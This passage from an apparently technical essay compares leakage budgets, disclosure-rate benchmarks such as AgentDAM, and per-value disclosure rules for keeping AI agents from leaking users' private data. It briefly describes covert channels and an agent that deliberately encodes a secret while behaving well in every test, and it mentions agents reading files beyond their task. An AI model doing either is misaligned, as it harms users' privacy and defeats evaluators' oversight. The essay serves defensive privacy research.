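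### Objections and replies

Critics can object that bits do not measure harm, since one bit can reveal whether a user is left-handed or whether the user has HIV. The usual reply is to use g-leakage, which weights each guess by its value, and to give each secret its own budget. A min-capacity budget also converts directly into a limit on expected harm. Suppose an insurer that correctly guesses a user's diagnosis would raise the user's premiums by $10,000. If it guesses blindly among 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the user's expected loss is $10. A budget that limits the channel to ten possible outcomes lets the expected loss rise at most tenfold, to $100.

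This reply covers harm from correct guesses better than harm from wrong ones. An agent that visits an MS centre as a decoy leaks fewer bits about the users who have MS, but an insurer might raise the premiums of a healthy user whose agent made the decoy visit. The budget counts the reduced leakage but not the harm to the healthy user. Where observers act on weak evidence, a developer should prefer defences that make every user look the same over defences that make some users look ill.

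Another objection is that *useful tasks have to leak*, so a strict budget forbids the task and a generous one excuses carelessness. The answer is to budget only for leakage above a baseline, and for some tasks the baseline follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are *n* diagnoses, each with its own clinic, and the agent must book the right clinic with probability at least *s* for every patient. Each clinic's column in the channel matrix then has an entry of at least *s*, so the column maxima add up to at least *ns*:

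min-capacity ≥ log₂(*ns*)

An agent with a 90% success rate on four possible diagnoses must leak at least log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 bits, to anyone who can see the booking. Revealing the diagnosis outright leaks at most 2 bits, only 0.15 more than the task requires. For open-ended tasks, nobody knows the minimum leakage, and a developer has an incentive to describe everything the product does as necessary. The minimum also depends on the observer, since a clinic has to learn why the patient is coming but the patient's internet provider does not.

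Many people who have worked with these measures find worst-case bounds too loose and averages too weak, and they are largely right. ADLER's charges averaged 72 nats on problems whose hidden numbers may contain a quarter of that, and an average can be low even when an agent exposes every patient with a rare disease. But an evaluator can report a worst-case limit together with the largest leak that any attack has achieved. If the limit is 12 bits and the best attack extracts 3, the true maximum is between 3 and 12, and both numbers are useful to a buyer. When the gap is wide, restricting the agent usually narrows it more than further testing does, because removing a choice is certain to lower the limit.

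Channels that nobody has listed are a more serious problem. *The Rainbow Books* acknowledge that no accepted method finds every timing channel, and a web browser has far more outward behaviour than a 1980s operating system. Auditing is a poor substitute for finding the channels because, as the same guide points out, a sender can encrypt what it leaks so that the logs don't show what got out, and ordinary use of a system can look the same as use of a covert channel.

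Developers can list what they allow instead of searching for what leaks. In the booking design, for example, any variation in the traffic beyond the one permitted choice is a bug. This approach does not cover anything outside the developer's description of the system, such as a clinic's receptionist telephoning the patient's home. A budget is therefore a guarantee only about a stated list of observations, and someone has to defend that list separately.

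*Lifetime budgets run out.* The booking design has almost nothing left after one appointment. This reflects the risk accurately, because observers don't forget what they have learned. A budget that refilled every month would hide that risk. If the user later needs a different clinic, the agent can ask for a larger budget and explain the risk. For example, raising the limit from 3.32 to 6.64 bits raises the highest chance of a correct guess from 1% to 10%. Knowing this, the user may reasonably accept the increase or telephone the clinic instead. The request has to stay on the user's device, because an outsider who saw it would learn something from its timing.

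Finally, *the numbers may be arbitrary*. Differential privacy has an exact definition, but companies can choose large values of ε, such as the possible daily total of 16 in Apple's data collection, and still advertise the method. The Orange Book based its figure of 100 bits per second on the speed of computer terminals, not on the harm a leak could do. Developers could easily set leakage budgets just as arbitrarily, by raising the limit until the product works.

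A budget derived from a tolerated chance of a correct guess is less arbitrary, because people can argue about whether 1% is acceptable without knowing information theory. Choosing that chance is still a value judgement. Rejecting any min-capacity budget at least as large as the secret would be a simple way to catch the worst abuses. For example, identifying one of 1,000 diagnoses takes about 10 bits, so a 16-bit budget would allow the whole secret to leak even if the software enforced it strictly.

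### Counting disclosures instead

Most tests of agent privacy count how often an agent discloses something it should not, rather than how many bits it leaks. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the software platform GitLab. Each task came with a private conversation or email thread that contained both useful and irrelevant details. In one task, an agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment, and the comment it wrote also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. A language model read the text of every action and marked any irrelevant private detail as a leak. With the default setup, most agents leaked in 12% to 46% of tasks.

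These rates are easy to understand, and they measure mistakes that matter to users. They can also be converted into bits under simple assumptions. Suppose an agent discloses one of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses in 12% of runs, and its other runs reveal nothing. An observer then guesses right about 12.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, a min-entropy leakage of 6.9 bits. To stay within the 3.32-bit budget of the booking design, the agent could disclose the diagnosis in at most 0.9% of runs. A benchmark of 246 tasks is slightly too small to show that an agent meets this limit, because one that passed every task could still have a leak rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

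The larger gap is that AgentDAM's judge looks for private details in the text of an action. A click on a link to a multiple sclerosis centre contains no such text, so an agent could reveal every user's diagnosis this way and still score a leak rate of zero.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report a joint test from June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They gave three agents 12 office and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, with no attacker involved. No agent completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no criteria about success and data handling. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive.

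This test covers failures that a leakage budget misses. Two of its five risk categories concern agents that retrieve more data than they need, or open records outside their task. If none of that data affects what outsiders see, the leakage is 0 bits, but a company would still want to know that its assistant had been reading salary files. Baek and colleagues also separate safe behaviour from failure to do the task. An agent that never sends the email can't put a secret in it, so they exclude that criterion from the safety score and report how often this happens. A leakage test needs a similar check, because an agent that does nothing would also score 0 bits.

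### Rules on necessary disclosure

A third kind of specification sets a rule for each piece of data. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a program that inspects every value an agent is about to send to an outside tool. The program checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, removes it, or asks the user. For example, it would send a hotel the dates of a stay, but it might ask the user before sending a passport number from their profile.

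In a test with four models, the rate of unauthorised disclosure fell from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks and from 76% to 6% on tasks with stricter privacy requirements. The agents still completed 97% of the tasks, assuming that users approved every request. The program also reduced unauthorised disclosure from 75% to 13% on 123 tasks from AgentDAM. It is less clear what still gets through. One analysis gives a rate of 5% for preferences and profile details, while another gives 55% for a low-risk group that includes preferences. Fu and Fu found rates of 2% or less for medical, financial and similar data.

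Such a rule handles context well. It may be fine to give a phone number to a courier but not to a coupon site, and a count of bits treats both disclosures the same unless each recipient has its own budget. The rule also suits tasks that require disclosure, because the user can approve the disclosure directly.

A rule that lets an agent share only the values a task needs is weak because it considers them one at a time. Suppose a service in a town of 50,000 people needs a user's date of birth and sex, and the rule permits both. Over 80 years of birth dates, there are about 58,000 combinations. If residents were spread evenly across them, about four in ten would have a combination that no one else in town shared. Each value was justified, but together they can identify the user. A ledger would count 14.8 bits for the date and 1 bit for sex, for a total of 15.8, which is more than the 15.6 bits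 needed to single out one resident. The rule also does little to stop an agent from revealing a diagnosis through its choice of clinic, because the booking tool needs the clinic's name.

| Case | Specification that handles it better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent types "recently divorced" into a shop's search bar | Rule on necessary disclosure | The value is visible and the task doesn't need it |
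| An agent sends a file to the wrong colleague | Rule or disclosure rate | The fault lies in who received it |
| An agent reads salary files without using them | Disclosure test that examines the whole run | Nothing leaves, so the leakage is zero |
| An agent opens the website of an MS centre | Leakage budget | The request contains no private value |
| Twenty harmless-looking requests reveal a six-digit code | Leakage budget | The harm appears only in the total |
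| An agent encodes a secret on purpose | Leakage budget enforced by software | The agent can behave well in every test |

Developers can combine the two kinds of rule. A rule on necessary disclosure can define what the clinic may learn, with the user's approval, which provides the baseline that a budget lacks. The budget then limits what the internet provider and other websites could infer from how the agent found the clinic.
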